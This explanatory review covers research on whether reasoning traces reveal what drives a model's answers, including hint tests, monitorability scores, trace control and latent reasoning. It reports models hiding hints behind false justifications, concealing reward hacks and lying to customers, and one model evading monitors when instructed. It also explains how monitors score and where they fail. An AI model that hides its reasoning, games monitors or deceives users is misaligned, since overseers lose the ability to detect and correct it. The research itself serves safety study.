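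They tried this on four reasoning models in the blackmail scenario. Statements about self-preservation, such as one that the model's survival takes precedence over ethics, disappeared after about one to four removals. Their importance was only 0.001 to 0.003, which suggests that the models' stated wish to survive did not lead to the blackmail. Sentences that planned the blackmail were harder to remove and had much larger effects. Part of that difference may come from how importance is measured, because a trace that never contains a plan to send a threat is unlikely to end with a threat.

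### Changing the checks in the Tower of Hanoi

*How Large Reasoning Models Solve Problems*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, tests whether self-checking affects the answer. The study gave gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b a task adapted from the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, and both solved about 95% of the problems at high reasoning effort.

The researchers identified six main patterns of reasoning in the traces, including finding an analogy, solving the problem strategically as a person might, and searching systematically. They found that checking was important to whether the strategic attempts succeeded.

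They then edited the model's checks of its steps, correcting the wrong ones and corrupting the right ones. In a Tower of Hanoi trace, for example, they could change a correct statement that a move is legal to say that it is illegal. They concluded that the checks causally affect the accuracy of the final solution.

The result is more convincing because the study edited checks in both directions. Corrupting a check could lower accuracy just because unexpected text disrupts the model, but that wouldn't explain why correcting a faulty check helps. Outsiders made these edits, so their effect may be larger or smaller than that of the model's own checks. The study also traced checking to a small number of experts, parts of a layer that the network uses only for some tokens.

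### Models trained on the wrong traces

The best-known sceptical experiments change the traces used in training instead of those the model writes later. In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), Valmeekam, Palod, Stechly, Kambhampati and colleagues trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. The models had about 380 million parameters and a vocabulary of 944 tokens that included no ordinary language.

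The training traces came from A*, a standard search algorithm that repeatedly explores the cell with the lowest sum of the distance already travelled and the estimated distance left. Its steps follow exact rules, so a program can check whether every step in a model's trace is valid, which nobody can do for thousands of words of English.

One group of models learned from 500,000 mazes, each with its own A* trace and the correct path. Another learned from the same mazes and paths, but the researchers had swapped the traces between mazes, so each trace described a search through an unrelated maze. A third group learned from mazes and paths without traces.

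| Traces used in training | Accuracy on the same kind of maze | Valid traces among correct answers | Accuracy on cave-like mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | No traces | 0.1% |
| Matching | 79.9% | 97.7% | 0.0% |
| Swapped | 83.3% | 0% | 11.7% |

The models trained on irrelevant traces did slightly better than those trained on correct ones, and far better than those trained without traces. The advantage was larger in a second set of experiments with a looser style of maze, at 89.1% against 56.2%. When the researchers swapped only some of the traces, accuracy fell, then recovered as the share of swapped traces approached 100%. They suggest that the model benefits from a consistent pattern in its training data, even if the pattern is unrelated to the problem.

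Reinforcement learning with GRPO did not tie traces more closely to answers. In the looser mazes, it raised the accuracy of the model trained on matching traces from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct answers with valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly in *Position* that people should verify the answer rather than treat the trace as a record of thinking, because traces can look convincing without supporting the answer. In their own experiment, people who saw a trace or a summary of one were more likely to trust the answer, even when it was wrong. They suggest that the trace acts as an addition to the prompt that makes a correct answer more likely, and that it need not make sense to a reader.

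### How far these results apply to large models

The swapped traces show that a model can gain accuracy from training on traces whose content is useless, but not that a model trained on useful traces ignores their content. The swapped models trained on half a million examples in which the trace had nothing to do with the maze, so training favored finding the path some other way. Writing a trace also gave them thousands of forward passes before the answer that the models trained only on paths did not have.

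Small models trained from scratch can also depend completely on their traces. In experiments by He and colleagues, accuracy fell to chance when filler replaced the running results. How much a model relies on its trace may depend on whether it can do the task without the written steps and on what its training traces contained.

The program counts a trace as invalid if it contains a single illegal step, even if the rest of the search is sound and useful. An invalid trace may therefore still have helped the model, but this explanation doesn't apply to the swapped traces, which described the wrong maze.

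It is harder to tell whether the results carry over to language models. Valmeekam and colleagues repeated the comparison by fine-tuning Qwen3 8B, a model already trained on ordinary text, and got largely consistent results. Kambhampati and colleagues report that Llama and Qwen models fine-tuned to answer questions did better when trained on incorrect traces than on correct ones. So the effect is not limited to tiny models that have never learned language. But these models were imitating traces the researchers supplied, whereas large reasoning models develop much of their reasoning through reinforcement learning on traces they generate themselves.

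The sceptics' claim is also narrower than it may sound. Valmeekam and colleagues write that traces can, but need not, have a meaning people could interpret. Kambhampati and colleagues exempt studies of how traces help the model itself, and give *Thought Anchors* as an example. They object to users reading the text as an explanation of the answer.

Every researcher Quanta Magazine interviewed agreed that negative findings about reasoning models, especially small open ones, may not apply to the latest commercial systems. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI called Apple's puzzle experiments wrong and said that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem they described. OpenAI released a summary of the chain of thought behind its model's solution to the unit distance problem, a well-known question in geometry, although Bubeck said it had released the chain of thought itself. Two experts rewrote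 the summary with the help of another model, so outsiders can't cut, edit or resample the original.

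## Testing whether the trace reveals what moved the answer

Editing a trace shows which written steps affect the answer, but something the model never wrote down can also affect it. To look for such influences, researchers ask the same question with and without a hint. They keep the cases in which the hint switched the answer to the hinted option, then count how often the trace mentions the hint.

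Suppose a model answers that 47 of the numbers up to 100 are divisible by 3 or 5. An investigator asks again, adding that a professor thinks the answer is 53. This time the model writes "33 + 20 = 53" and answers 53, without mentioning the professor. The error in the trace looks like an ordinary mistake, and only comparing the two answers suggests that the hint caused it.

A trace like this one, which leaves out the professor, is evidence against faithfulness, the degree to which a trace shows what actually produced the answer. If the professor does appear in the trace, it passes the test, but it may still be wrong about how much the hint affected the answer.

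### Anthropic's 2025 study

In April 2025, Anthropic published the best-known test of this kind. The company added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions from MMLU and from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and gave them to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1.

| Hint | What the model saw |
|---|---|
| Opinion | A remark that a Stanford professor favours one option |
| Earlier answer | A previous turn in which the model appeared to choose that option |
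| Visual mark | A symbol beside the right option in every example, and beside the hinted one in the question |
| Metadata | Data attached to the question that listed an answer |
| Grading code | A piece of code showing which answer would pass |
| Unauthorized access | A statement that the model had broken into a system and found the answer |

When a hint changed the answer, Claude mentioned it 25% of the time on average and R1 39%. For the group of hints that included unauthorized access, Claude mentioned the hint 41% of the time and R1 19%. Traces that left out the hint were, on average, much longer than those that mentioned it.

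Some answers change whenever a model tries a question again, so the study corrected for chance. Suppose each question has four options, and after a hint is added, 30% of answers switch to the hinted option and 4% switch to one of the other two. If chance switches are spread evenly, about 2 of the 30 points are due to chance and the hint caused the other 28, or 93% of the switches to the hinted option. Dividing the raw rate at which the model mentions the hint by this share raises it from 25% to about 27%.

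The correction works less well when the hint is right. A model that failed a question the first time may solve it on the second attempt without using the hint, so chance switches are more likely to land on the hinted option than on the others. The test then counts the model's trace as unfaithful for not mentioning the hint, even though the hint didn't influence the answer.

Anthropic also trained an earlier version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reinforcement learning on hard mathematics and coding problems, expecting it to rely more on its trace and so mention hints more often. The rate of mentions rose at first but levelled off at 28% on MMLU and 20% on GPQA.

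In another experiment, Anthropic rewarded the model for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The model learned to do this in over 99% of cases, but in most of the test scenarios it mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. Instead, it often wrote a false justification for the wrong answer. The training did not reward the model for mentioning the hint, so the result shows what can happen without that incentive.

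### Hints that take work to use

Anthropic acknowledged that its tasks were too easy to require a trace. A model can copy an option from the prompt without writing any steps, so the hint need not appear in the trace. A harder question doesn't change this, because copying the hinted answer is just as easy, and Anthropic found that the models mentioned hints less often on harder questions. The difficulty of the question should matter less than whether the model has to work something out to use the hint.

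Emmons and colleagues tested this in 2025 by giving Gemini models two kinds of hint on GPQA questions. A simple hint stated the answer in the metadata, while a complex one gave a rule from which the model had to calculate it. Simple hints often changed the models' answers without being mentioned in the trace. With complex hints, the models chose the target answer about as often as they did with no hint, so there was little sign that these hints influenced answers without appearing in the trace.

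This supports the limited conclusion that an influence is harder to leave out of the trace when the model needs written steps to use it. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) makes a similar case for monitoring. METR concluded from its experiments that traces might contain enough information for developers to monitor models in practice, even if they don't include everything relevant to a decision.

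*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* points out that a trace that omits the hint may be incomplete without being false, because any account of a large parallel computation in ordinary language has to leave things out. In the counting example, "33 + 20 = 53" could be a real step in the model's reasoning, and the hint may only have stopped the model from looking for a mistake. This objection is weaker when the trace argues for an answer that the model would otherwise have rejected.

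### Who decides whether the trace mentions the hint

The results also depend on the judge. For example, a trace might include "the professor's answer agrees with mine" after a full calculation. A keyword search would count this as a mention, but a stricter judge would check whether the model needed the hint to reach its answer.

*Lie to Me* (2026) used both approaches on open-weight models. Software first searched each trace for phrases linked to the hint, and then a panel of language models judged whether the answer depended on the hint. Claude Sonnet 4 separately judged all 10,276 cases in which the hint had influenced the answer, across five kinds of hint. The study compared the two sets of judgments with each other, not with hand-labelled traces, so their agreement doesn't show that either was right.

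*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) compared three such classifiers on twelve models with 7 billion to 1 trillion parameters, and their disagreements showed how much the measured rate depends on the definition. The language-model judges received only the first 4,000 characters of each trace, perhaps 700 words, so they would have missed any later mention of the hint. R1's 39% in the Anthropic study came from a different prompt, model version and judge, so a different figure elsewhere may not mean that the model differs.

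### From faithfulness to monitorability

Nobody has a full record of what produced an answer to check a trace against. OpenAI's researchers therefore study monitorability, which is how well an observer can infer a stated property of the model's behaviour from its trace, its actions or both. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that uses 2 × 2 = 4 during a long multiplication without writing it down. The trace is not completely faithful, but any monitor that knows the same fact can still follow it.

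A monitor is usually another language model that reads the trace and answers a question about it. It can fail because the trace lacks the relevant information, because the information is hard to understand, or because the monitor itself makes a mistake. A monitorability score therefore depends on both the monitor and the model being monitored.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced 13 evaluations in 24 environments, using three kinds of test. The last column shows how each kind might apply to the counting question.

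| Test | What the monitor must infer | In the counting question |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Whether an added influence changed the answer | Did the professor's opinion lead the model to 53? |
| Process | Which steps the model took | Did it subtract the multiples of 15? |
| Outcome-property | Whether the output has a property that a grader can measure | If the task was to write a program that counts, does the program just print 47? |

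Each type of test has a weakness. Hints may have little effect on some models. A process test relies on experts to list the valid solutions, so if a model finds another one, such as listing all 47 numbers, a correct monitor can look wrong. An outcome test can mislabel honest work, for example if a coding task meant to be impossible without cheating turns out to have a real solution.

OpenAI found that monitors did much better with traces than with actions and outputs alone in almost every setting, and that longer traces were easier to monitor. In two large reinforcement learning runs, monitorability rose in the early steps and did not materially fall afterwards. Asking the model a follow-up question, such as whether it had meaningfully used the hint, also helped. Most of the benefit came from the trace the model wrote while considering the follow-up, not from its answer.

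### How the score works

The score is called g-mean², and Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues give its basic form:

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate.

The true positive rate is the share of real cases that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate is the share of other cases that it does not flag. The name comes from the geometric mean, which is the square root of the product of the two rates.

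Suppose a model writes 100 programs and cheats in 40. The monitor flags 30 of those 40 (75%) and clears 54 of the 60 honest programs (90%), so the score is 0.75 × 0.90 = 0.675. A monitor that flags everything scores 0 because it clears no honest programs, and one that flags a random half of all the programs scores about 0.25.

The g-mean² score doesn't change just because a model misbehaves more often. F1, a common alternative, does change, because it depends on the share of the monitor's flags that are right. *CoT monitorability* (2026) gives the example of a monitor with true positive and true negative rates of 99%, applied to models that cheat at different rates. F1 is 0.99 for a model that cheats 90% of the time and about 0.66 for one that cheats 1% of the time, while g-mean² is 0.98 for both.

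Intervention tests need a different formula, because an investigator can't tell whether a hint caused a particular answer. *OwlSight* (2026) sets out the formula OpenAI's researchers devised. Suppose a model answers the counting question 100 times without the hint and 100 times with it.

| | Answers of 53 | Other answers |
|---|---|---|
| Without the hint | 20 | 80 |
| With the hint | 80 | 20 |

The model would probably have given about 20 of the 80 answers of 53 anyway, so the hint accounts for about 60. If the monitor flags 48 of the 80, the formula credits it with a true positive rate of 48 / 60 = 80%. In general,

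adjusted true positive rate = share of hinted answers flagged / share of hinted answers due to the hint,

with a maximum of 1. In this case, it is 0.60 / 0.75 = 0.80.

The true negative rate covers both sets of answers. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) explains that this prevents a monitor from scoring well only by clearing answers given without the hint. If the monitor clears 90 of the 100 answers without the hint and 18 of the 20 other answers with it, both rates are 90%, and so is their geometric mean. The score is 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72.

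This score is correct only if all 48 of the monitor's flags are among the 60 answers the hint caused. But the flags might include all 20 answers the model would have given anyway, in which case the monitor caught only 28 of the 60, or 47%. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) shows that the standard formula gives only an upper limit on the share of hint-caused answers a monitor catches, and proposes reporting the lower limit too. Taking more samples doesn't remove the gap between the two limits if the model sometimes gives the hinted answer without the hint.

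Small samples are a separate problem, because with 30 answers for each version of a question, a useless hint will often appear to have an effect. Guan and colleagues now use 60% of the samples to decide whether the effect is large enough to study and the rest to calculate the score, so that the same chance result doesn't count twice. In their earlier results, monitorability on a test of sandbagging (deliberately doing badly) had seemed to fall late in a training run. With the new method, too few questions showed a real effect for them to report a score.

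### GPT-6 Astra compared with GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI ran these tests on GPT-6 Astra without asking it to hide anything. GPT-5.6 Sol was both the comparison model and the monitor.

| What the monitor could see | Astra's score compared with Sol's |
|---|---|
| The trace | Lower at most lengths, with a smaller gap for longer traces |
| Actions and outputs | Higher |
| The trace, actions and outputs | Lower at most lengths |

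Most of the gap between Astra's and Sol's trace scores arose because Astra's traces were shorter, often omitted or weakened the evidence, and were more often empty or nearly empty. At medium reasoning effort, Astra's traces were much shorter than Sol's and scored lower in almost every environment.

Comparing traces of equal length shows whether Astra's text is less informative for its length, but it may compare Astra at high effort with Sol at low effort. A company that runs Astra at medium effort gets the short traces, so comparing the models at the same effort setting better reflects what it would see.

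In three environments, including a coding test and a test of secret side tasks, the gap largely closed in longer traces. It remained in two others, one about destructive actions and one in which health questions included a patient's opinion. There, the added influence shifted Astra's answers, but the trace contained what looked like an independent reason, much as in Anthropic's study.

Astra also scored lower on the coding test when OpenAI compared short traces of equal length. It tended to describe a workaround as ordinary code organization, while Sol was more open about bypassing a restriction. OpenAI doesn't treat this as proof of deliberate concealment, and attributes most of the score gap to the monitor's cutoff between acceptable and suspicious code.

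Some of Astra's higher scores from actions reflect a real improvement. In the test with patients' opinions and in one with encoded science questions, its final answers acknowledged the added influence more often. But on the side tasks, Astra scored higher partly because it hid a violation less skilfully. In two other environments, the difference came from the monitor's mistakes about Sol, which in one of them amounted to just two missed violations. So a higher score can mean that a model is more open, that it is worse at concealment, or that the monitor made mistakes about the other model.

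### When a model can control its trace

Monitoring is more trustworthy if a model can't easily change what it writes while reasoning. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* introduced CoT-Control, a set of over 13,000 tasks that measures this ability. Each task combines a problem from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the trace, such as to use only lowercase letters or avoid certain words. The score is the share of traces that follow the instruction.

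The 13 models in the original study, published in March 2026, scored between 0.1% and 15.4%. Larger models had somewhat more control, while longer reasoning and more reinforcement learning reduced it. In one version of Olmo 3, control fell more than tenfold during training. Models often wrote that they were breaking the instruction and then kept breaking it.

Astra's results were very different. Because long traces are harder to control, OpenAI compared traces of similar length, using only the question-answering tasks.

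| Model | Share of traces with 750 to 1,250 tokens that followed the instruction |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

The increase appeared across all three sets of questions and all eight kinds of instruction. Astra's control also grew during reinforcement learning, unlike that of earlier models. OpenAI is still investigating why, and its *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) lists reinforcement learning and model-generated data as possible causes.

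Cheng (2026) writes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Gemini 3.1 Pro has even stronger control than Astra, but that nobody noticed when Gemini was released because CoT-Control didn't exist yet.

Two examples show why it matters what kind of control a model has over its trace. Astra solved a physics problem while alternating capital and lowercase letters throughout its trace, as instructed, and the trace still contained all the equations. OpenAI also asked Astra which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told it to think about something else. Astra's trace described sunlight on a wooden desk, and it still answered correctly. That trace reveals nothing about how Astra found the answer, though Astra may only have needed to recall a name.

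If a model can control what it writes in its trace, readers can infer less when the trace doesn't mention a hint. Suppose a hint influences 20% of a model's answers. If the model mentions the hint in 90% of those cases, then the hint influenced only about 2% of the answers whose traces don't mention it. If the model mentions it in only 40%, the figure rises to 13%. A model that can choose what to write could go from 90% to 40% even if hints influenced it just as often.

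However, CoT-Control measures what a model can do when instructed, and a model that can leave something out may not do so without being told to. In separate tests, OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitoring, and it sometimes succeeded. But OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide reasoning a task requires inside unrelated text.

### Training traces to be informative

Trying to fix this by rewarding traces that look honest can backfire. Cheng quotes a small experiment from Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, in which training put pressure on the trace. The share of reward hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without that pressure, the model mentioned hacks at a roughly constant rate.

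Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose a reward that uses no monitor and no labels for bad behaviour. It measures how much a trace helps to predict the output that follows. The model writes several traces and outputs for the same question, as in GRPO, and the training software calculates how likely each output would be after each trace. The reward for a trace is

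(1 / length of its output) × ln(probability of the output after this trace / average probability of that output after all the traces).

Suppose the output is the single token "47" and the model wrote four traces. If "47" has a probability of 0.8 after its own trace and 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2 after the others, the average is 0.4 and the reward is ln(0.8/0.4), or about 0.69. If it has a probability of 0.8 after all four, the reward is 0, because its own trace predicts the answer no better than the others do.

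A model could earn this reward by inventing a private code in which, say, an unrelated word always leads to "47". To discourage this, the method penalizes changes to the outputs that follow a given trace. It also caps the reward for traces that are already informative, so that training concentrates on less informative ones.

Anwar and colleagues first tested the method on gpt-oss-120b after training it to write shorter traces, which had made the traces less complete. On GPQA, the method recovered 56.3% of the lost monitorability, as scored by a language model, while keeping 80.2% of the reduction in length. On AIME problems it recovered only 23.6%, so the paper's claim to recover "most or all" of the loss is too strong for AIME.

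They then tried it on two models whose traces had come to conceal bad behaviour. One was a small Qwen model that cheated on coding tests, and the other was a version of gpt-oss-120b that lied to customers about faulty products.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Coding: programs that cheat | 86.3% | 26.6% |
| Coding: cheating that the monitor catches | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| Coding: false alarms | 2.9% | 3.9% |
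| Customer service: conversations about a faulty product in which the model denies the fault | 55.6% | 24.5% |
| Customer service: denials that the monitor catches | 39.5% | 93.1% |

Length explains little of the gain in coding. When Anwar and colleagues rewarded traces only for being longer, until the traces reached a similar length, the monitor caught only 3.9% of the cheating. Removing copies of the final answer from the traces also made little difference.

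The training changed the models' behaviour as well as their traces, which makes the gains harder to interpret. In coding, the model mostly switched to traces that led to honest programs, and the monitor still missed more than 60% of the remaining cheating.

The method also made unsafe answers easier to predict in models whose traces had not been degraded. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, one monitor's average accuracy across safe and unsafe answers rose from 63.8% to 74.6%, although the traces became shorter. The gain seems to come partly from a drop in traces where the model plans to comply with a harmful request but then answers safely. But cutting the traces short had no more effect on the outcome than before, so a trace can come to predict the answer better without having more influence on it.

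Anwar and colleagues call for more work on how well the gains persist under continued training and attempts to evade monitoring, particularly as models get better at solving problems without writing any steps.

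## Measuring reasoning that is never written down, with GPT-6 Astra as the case

A model can keep a step out of its trace only if it can do that step without writing. Papers call the amount of work it can do this way its no-CoT (no chain-of-thought) capability, and testers measure it by making the model answer immediately. GPT-6 Astra has much higher no-CoT capability than earlier OpenAI models, and researchers disagree about whether its network design is the reason.

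### How long a task can a model do without writing?

Testers forbid the model to write any steps and give it tasks with a known or estimated human completion time. They usually report the 50% time horizon, which is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a forum post from September 2026, applies this method to Astra using 37 benchmarks from an earlier study, *Think Fast*. The answer is a single token in 31 of them and longer, such as a program, in the other 6. The prompt told Astra to give the final answer "as the very first token of your reply and stop". Astra complied almost perfectly and used no hidden reasoning tokens.

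| Benchmark, answered without a trace | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Causal reasoning | 44% | 100% |
| N-hop lookup (chains of up to ten lookups) | 63% | 100% |
| ARC-AGI-1 puzzles | 28% | 92% |
| ARC-AGI-2 puzzles | 1% | 55% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 64% | 89% |
| Crosswords | 14% | 24% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |

Many of the largest gains are on tasks that take several steps in a row, although Sudoku, another such task, barely improved. Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks.

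To get a time horizon from such results, the researchers fitted a curve of success against human time. It can be written as

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^a),

where t is the time a person needs, h is the horizon and a sets how steeply success falls. When t equals h, the success rate is 50%.

The fit on the 31 single-token benchmarks was imprecise because Astra scored 98% or more on ten of the suite's benchmarks and few tasks were long enough to make it fail. The estimated horizon was 2.5 hours, with a 95% interval from 13 minutes to far beyond the longest task. The researchers then added ten hypothetical benchmarks with human times from 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail every question. This lowered the estimated horizon, *h*, to 18.7 minutes, with *a* ≈ 0.55.

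| Time a person needs | Success rate on the fitted curve |
|---|---|
| 1.5 minutes | 80% |
| 18.7 minutes | 50% |
| 1 hour | 34% |
| 2 hours | 26% |

The last row shows how rough the fit still is, since the researchers had entered 0% for the imaginary two-hour tasks. When a commenter asked what justified the zeros, they replied that Astra already does badly on some short puzzles, so it would surely fail much longer ones, but they accepted that the method was "not super principled". When they dropped the benchmarks that Astra had mastered instead of adding imaginary ones, they got a horizon of 9.2 minutes. Overall, they estimate that the horizon is between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably 15 to 40 minutes.

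GPT-5.5's horizon was 3.0 minutes, but its interval runs from 50 seconds to 62 minutes and overlaps Astra's. The scores on individual benchmarks are therefore better evidence of an increase than the two horizons are.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) separately estimated Astra's horizon at 30 minutes, using only mathematics. According to OpenAI, the institute warned that this figure may be too high if Astra had seen some of the questions in training. Even the low end of the forum post's range is ahead of the forecast in *Think Fast*, which predicted from data up to April 2026 that horizons could pass 7 minutes by 2028.

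### What a high score does and does not show

A high no-trace score means that the model can answer without writing out its reasoning, which weakens any argument that the text must contain the real reasoning. Suppose a model can answer at once that 47 of the numbers up to 100 are divisible by 3 or 5. When it is allowed to write a trace, the trace may record the steps that produced 47, or it may add steps to an answer that the network had already computed. The no-trace score is the same in both cases, so an investigator still has to edit or resample the trace to find out which happened.

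A horizon of 20 minutes also doesn't mean that the network does 20 minutes of human-like thought, since a person might need that long to work out a fact that the model recalls. On the benchmarks where Astra's horizon could be measured separately, it ranged from about 15 seconds for KenKen, a number puzzle, to 2.6 hours for spotting sabotage in a record of an agent's actions. A single average hides most of this variation. It is also a poor guide to reliability, because the 80% horizon on the same curve is only a minute and a half.

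The score also depends on how much text surrounds the question. When the researchers added the numbers 1 to 500 to the prompt as filler, Astra's accuracy in competition mathematics rose by 12.4 percentage points. On one test of strategic scheming, 10 filler numbers lowered accuracy by 14.2 points. Rows of dots had not helped the much older model in Anthropic's 2023 experiments. Filler gives the network more positions at which to compute and store activations, even though it contains no intermediate results, and Astra seems able to use these positions on some tasks.

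How well a model can reason without a written trace matters for monitoring because it may limit what the model can hide. OpenAI's tests had found no sign of Astra hiding necessary reasoning in unrelated text, so OpenAI concluded that the risk of evasion "may largely be bounded to lower reasoning tasks". If so, a harmful plan that is too hard to work out without writing should leave signs in the trace.

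That limit is looser than it sounds, because a model could write down the harmless parts of a plan, such as file names and dates, and leave out only its purpose. An agent working for hours also gets many chances to do a few minutes' worth of unwritten work, since each tool result gives it new text to respond to. One commenter on the forum post thought Astra might already be impossible to monitor in the ways that matter, while another argued that 15 to 60 minutes is too short to plan an escape past competent monitors.

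### Why better prediction brings more unwritten reasoning

On 10 November 2026, OpenAI published a study of how pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and model-generated data affect monitorability. The study measured monitorability indirectly, by testing how capable a model is without a reasoning trace and how well it can control its trace.

| Factor | Effect that OpenAI reported |
|---|---|
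| Lower perplexity in the base model | Better reasoning without a trace |
| Some changes to the architecture | Better reasoning without a trace |
| Reinforcement learning | Can increase control over the trace |
| Model-generated training data | Can increase control over the trace |

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. To calculate it, a tester looks at the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next:

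perplexity = exp(average of −ln(probability of each actual token)).

If a model gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 to three successive tokens, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. A perfect predictor would score 1. Two models' perplexities are comparable only on the same text, and differences in how they split it into tokens can still distort the comparison.

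Getting better at predicting text could plausibly lead models to do more unwritten reasoning, because ordinary text often gives results without the working. An answer key might read "Question 12: 47". To give "47" a high probability, the network has to work out the answer within the available forward passes or remember it, and pretraining rewards both.

*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, a LessWrong post by draganover (2026), also reports this link. In the data draganover collected, the perplexity of base models correlates strongly with the no-trace capability of the models later trained from them. The post calls on all leading developers to publish this relationship for their own models, as OpenAI has done.

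A correlation across models doesn't show that lower perplexity is the cause. Larger networks tend to predict better and also have more layers in which to compute an answer, so size could explain the correlation. The practical problem is the same either way, because pretraining consists of lowering perplexity, and no developer can stop doing that without giving up much of the improvement in its models.

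The finding on reinforcement learning reverses OpenAI's March 2026 result, in which more of this training was associated with less control. OpenAI calls its two measures imperfect but still concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as they become more intelligent.

### Running the same layers twice

The looped transformer, also known as recurrent depth, is one architecture that adds unwritten computation. It sends a token's activations through the same stack of layers more than once before producing the next token.

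Raschka explains the design with Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open-weight model that has 22 transformer blocks, or layers. The activations go through all 22 blocks twice, in the same order. The second pass reuses the weights from the first, so the model gets the depth of a 44-block network without adding any.

The saving is mostly in memory for the weights. The network still has to compute 44 blocks and store separate attention data for each round. Nanbeige's developers tried sharing that data between rounds, which halved the storage but made the model worse. They also found that a third round improved the model too little to be worth adding.

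Other models vary the number of rounds. ByteDance's Ouro-Thinking 2.6B runs 48 blocks four times, for 192 block applications in total. The Universal Transformer, from 2018, can stop after a different number of rounds for each token. In Mixture-of-Recursions, a 2025 design, a small trained component sets how many rounds each token gets.

Looping seems to help with computation more than with memory. Raschka describes a 2025 paper, *Beyond Parameters*, that tested the two separately. Reusing blocks barely changed how much information a model could memorize but improved its results on multistep mathematics. *SMELT*, from September 2026, compared looped and ordinary networks with about the same computation per token, parameter count and attention storage. It estimated that looped networks needed 6.8% to 18% less training computation to predict text equally well.

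### Passing internal states from token to token

A looped transformer still produces a token at the end of its rounds, however many it runs, and that token is still the only route from the last layer back to the first layer of a later pass. Running more rounds only lengthens the computation between two written tokens.

A different kind of network passes an internal state forward as well as the token. Raschka gives the example of the Full-bandwidth transformer, from August 2026, which combines the final activation of the previous token with the token just chosen as input for the next pass. Information from the late layers can then reach the early ones without being put into words, for as long as the model generates text.

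For a network with 22 blocks that writes 1,000 tokens, the longest possible chain of block applications that doesn't go through a written token is as follows.

| Design | Longest unwritten chain |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 22 |
| The same blocks run twice for each token | 44 |
| Final state passed to the next token | 22 × 1,000 = 22,000 |

The design sets these limits, and a trained model may use far less. But the limits explain why safety researchers worry much more about the last row than about the second. They call reasoning in a form that people can't reliably understand "neuralese". Hashim (2026) explains in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that they fear competition will push companies towards it because plain English is an inefficient way to pass on information.

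The evidence that passing states shortens traces is thin so far. In the Full-bandwidth experiments, a billion-parameter base model wrote shorter traces on MATH-500 with equal or better accuracy. The shortening disappeared after instruction tuning, and the study did not establish whether the shorter traces were less faithful.

### Backtracking without words

Latent reasoning is extra computation that a model does in its activations instead of in text. In one small latent reasoning model, this computation included something like the revisions in a written trace.

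In *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, Cui and Ye (2026) studied Huginn, a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters. It has two opening layers, a repeated block of four layers, and two closing layers. They ran the block 30 times, so each token went through 124 layer applications.

Huginn's developers varied the number of rounds at random during training, so its closing layers can turn the activations into an answer after any round. Cui and Ye could therefore record the answer the model would have given if it had stopped after round 1, round 2 and so on. Most networks don't allow such an exact reading, because their closing layers were trained only on the output of all the layers before them.

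The researchers wrote 260 four-option questions and ran each one with the options in 25 different orders. One question was how starfish are classified, given that they aren't fish despite their name. In the early rounds, the model spread its probability across the options. It then gave the highest probability to "fish", and later to "echinoderm", the correct answer.

Cui and Ye counted a case as backtracking if one answer led for at least three rounds, another then led for at least three, and the model gave the second as its final answer. This happened in 32% of cases. The answer the model abandoned was usually the wrong option closest in meaning to the question.

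| Abandoned answer | Share of backtracks |
|---|---|
| Wrong option most similar to the question | 72% |
| Second most similar | 22% |
| Least similar | 6% |

They compare the 72% with a chance rate of 25%, for four options. But the three rows add up to 100%, so every abandoned answer was one of the three wrong options, and chance is closer to 33%. The 72% is still more than twice that, which suggests that the early rounds pick an option by its superficial similarity to the question and the later rounds sometimes replace that choice.

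The model's final answer was right 52% of the time when it backtracked, and this accuracy was 34% higher than when it didn't. If the 34% is a relative increase, the model was right about 39% of the time without backtracking. In nearly half of the backtracks, it replaced one wrong answer with another.

Comparing cases with and without a revision is as risky here as with written traces, because the two groups may contain different questions. It is better to compare earlier and later rounds of the same case, which the recordings also allow. In about half of these cases, stopping early would have given a wrong answer and continuing gave a right one. This is good evidence that the later rounds corrected errors. However, the table has no row for correct answers that the model abandoned, so either there were none or the count left them out.

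Cui and Ye also report that the model's answers kept changing for 54% more rounds when the wrong options were plausible than when they were obviously unrelated. In their abstract, they describe this as a 54% reduction for the easier questions, but the same numbers give a reduction of about 35%.

This experiment shows that a missing "wait" in a trace is poor evidence that the model revised nothing. It doesn't show that a large commercial model revises its answers in the same way, because Huginn is small, the questions had only four options, and 30 rounds are far more than the two in Nanbeige. The readings also show which option was ahead in each round, but not why the model changed its answer.

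### Does GPT-6 Astra use repeated layers?

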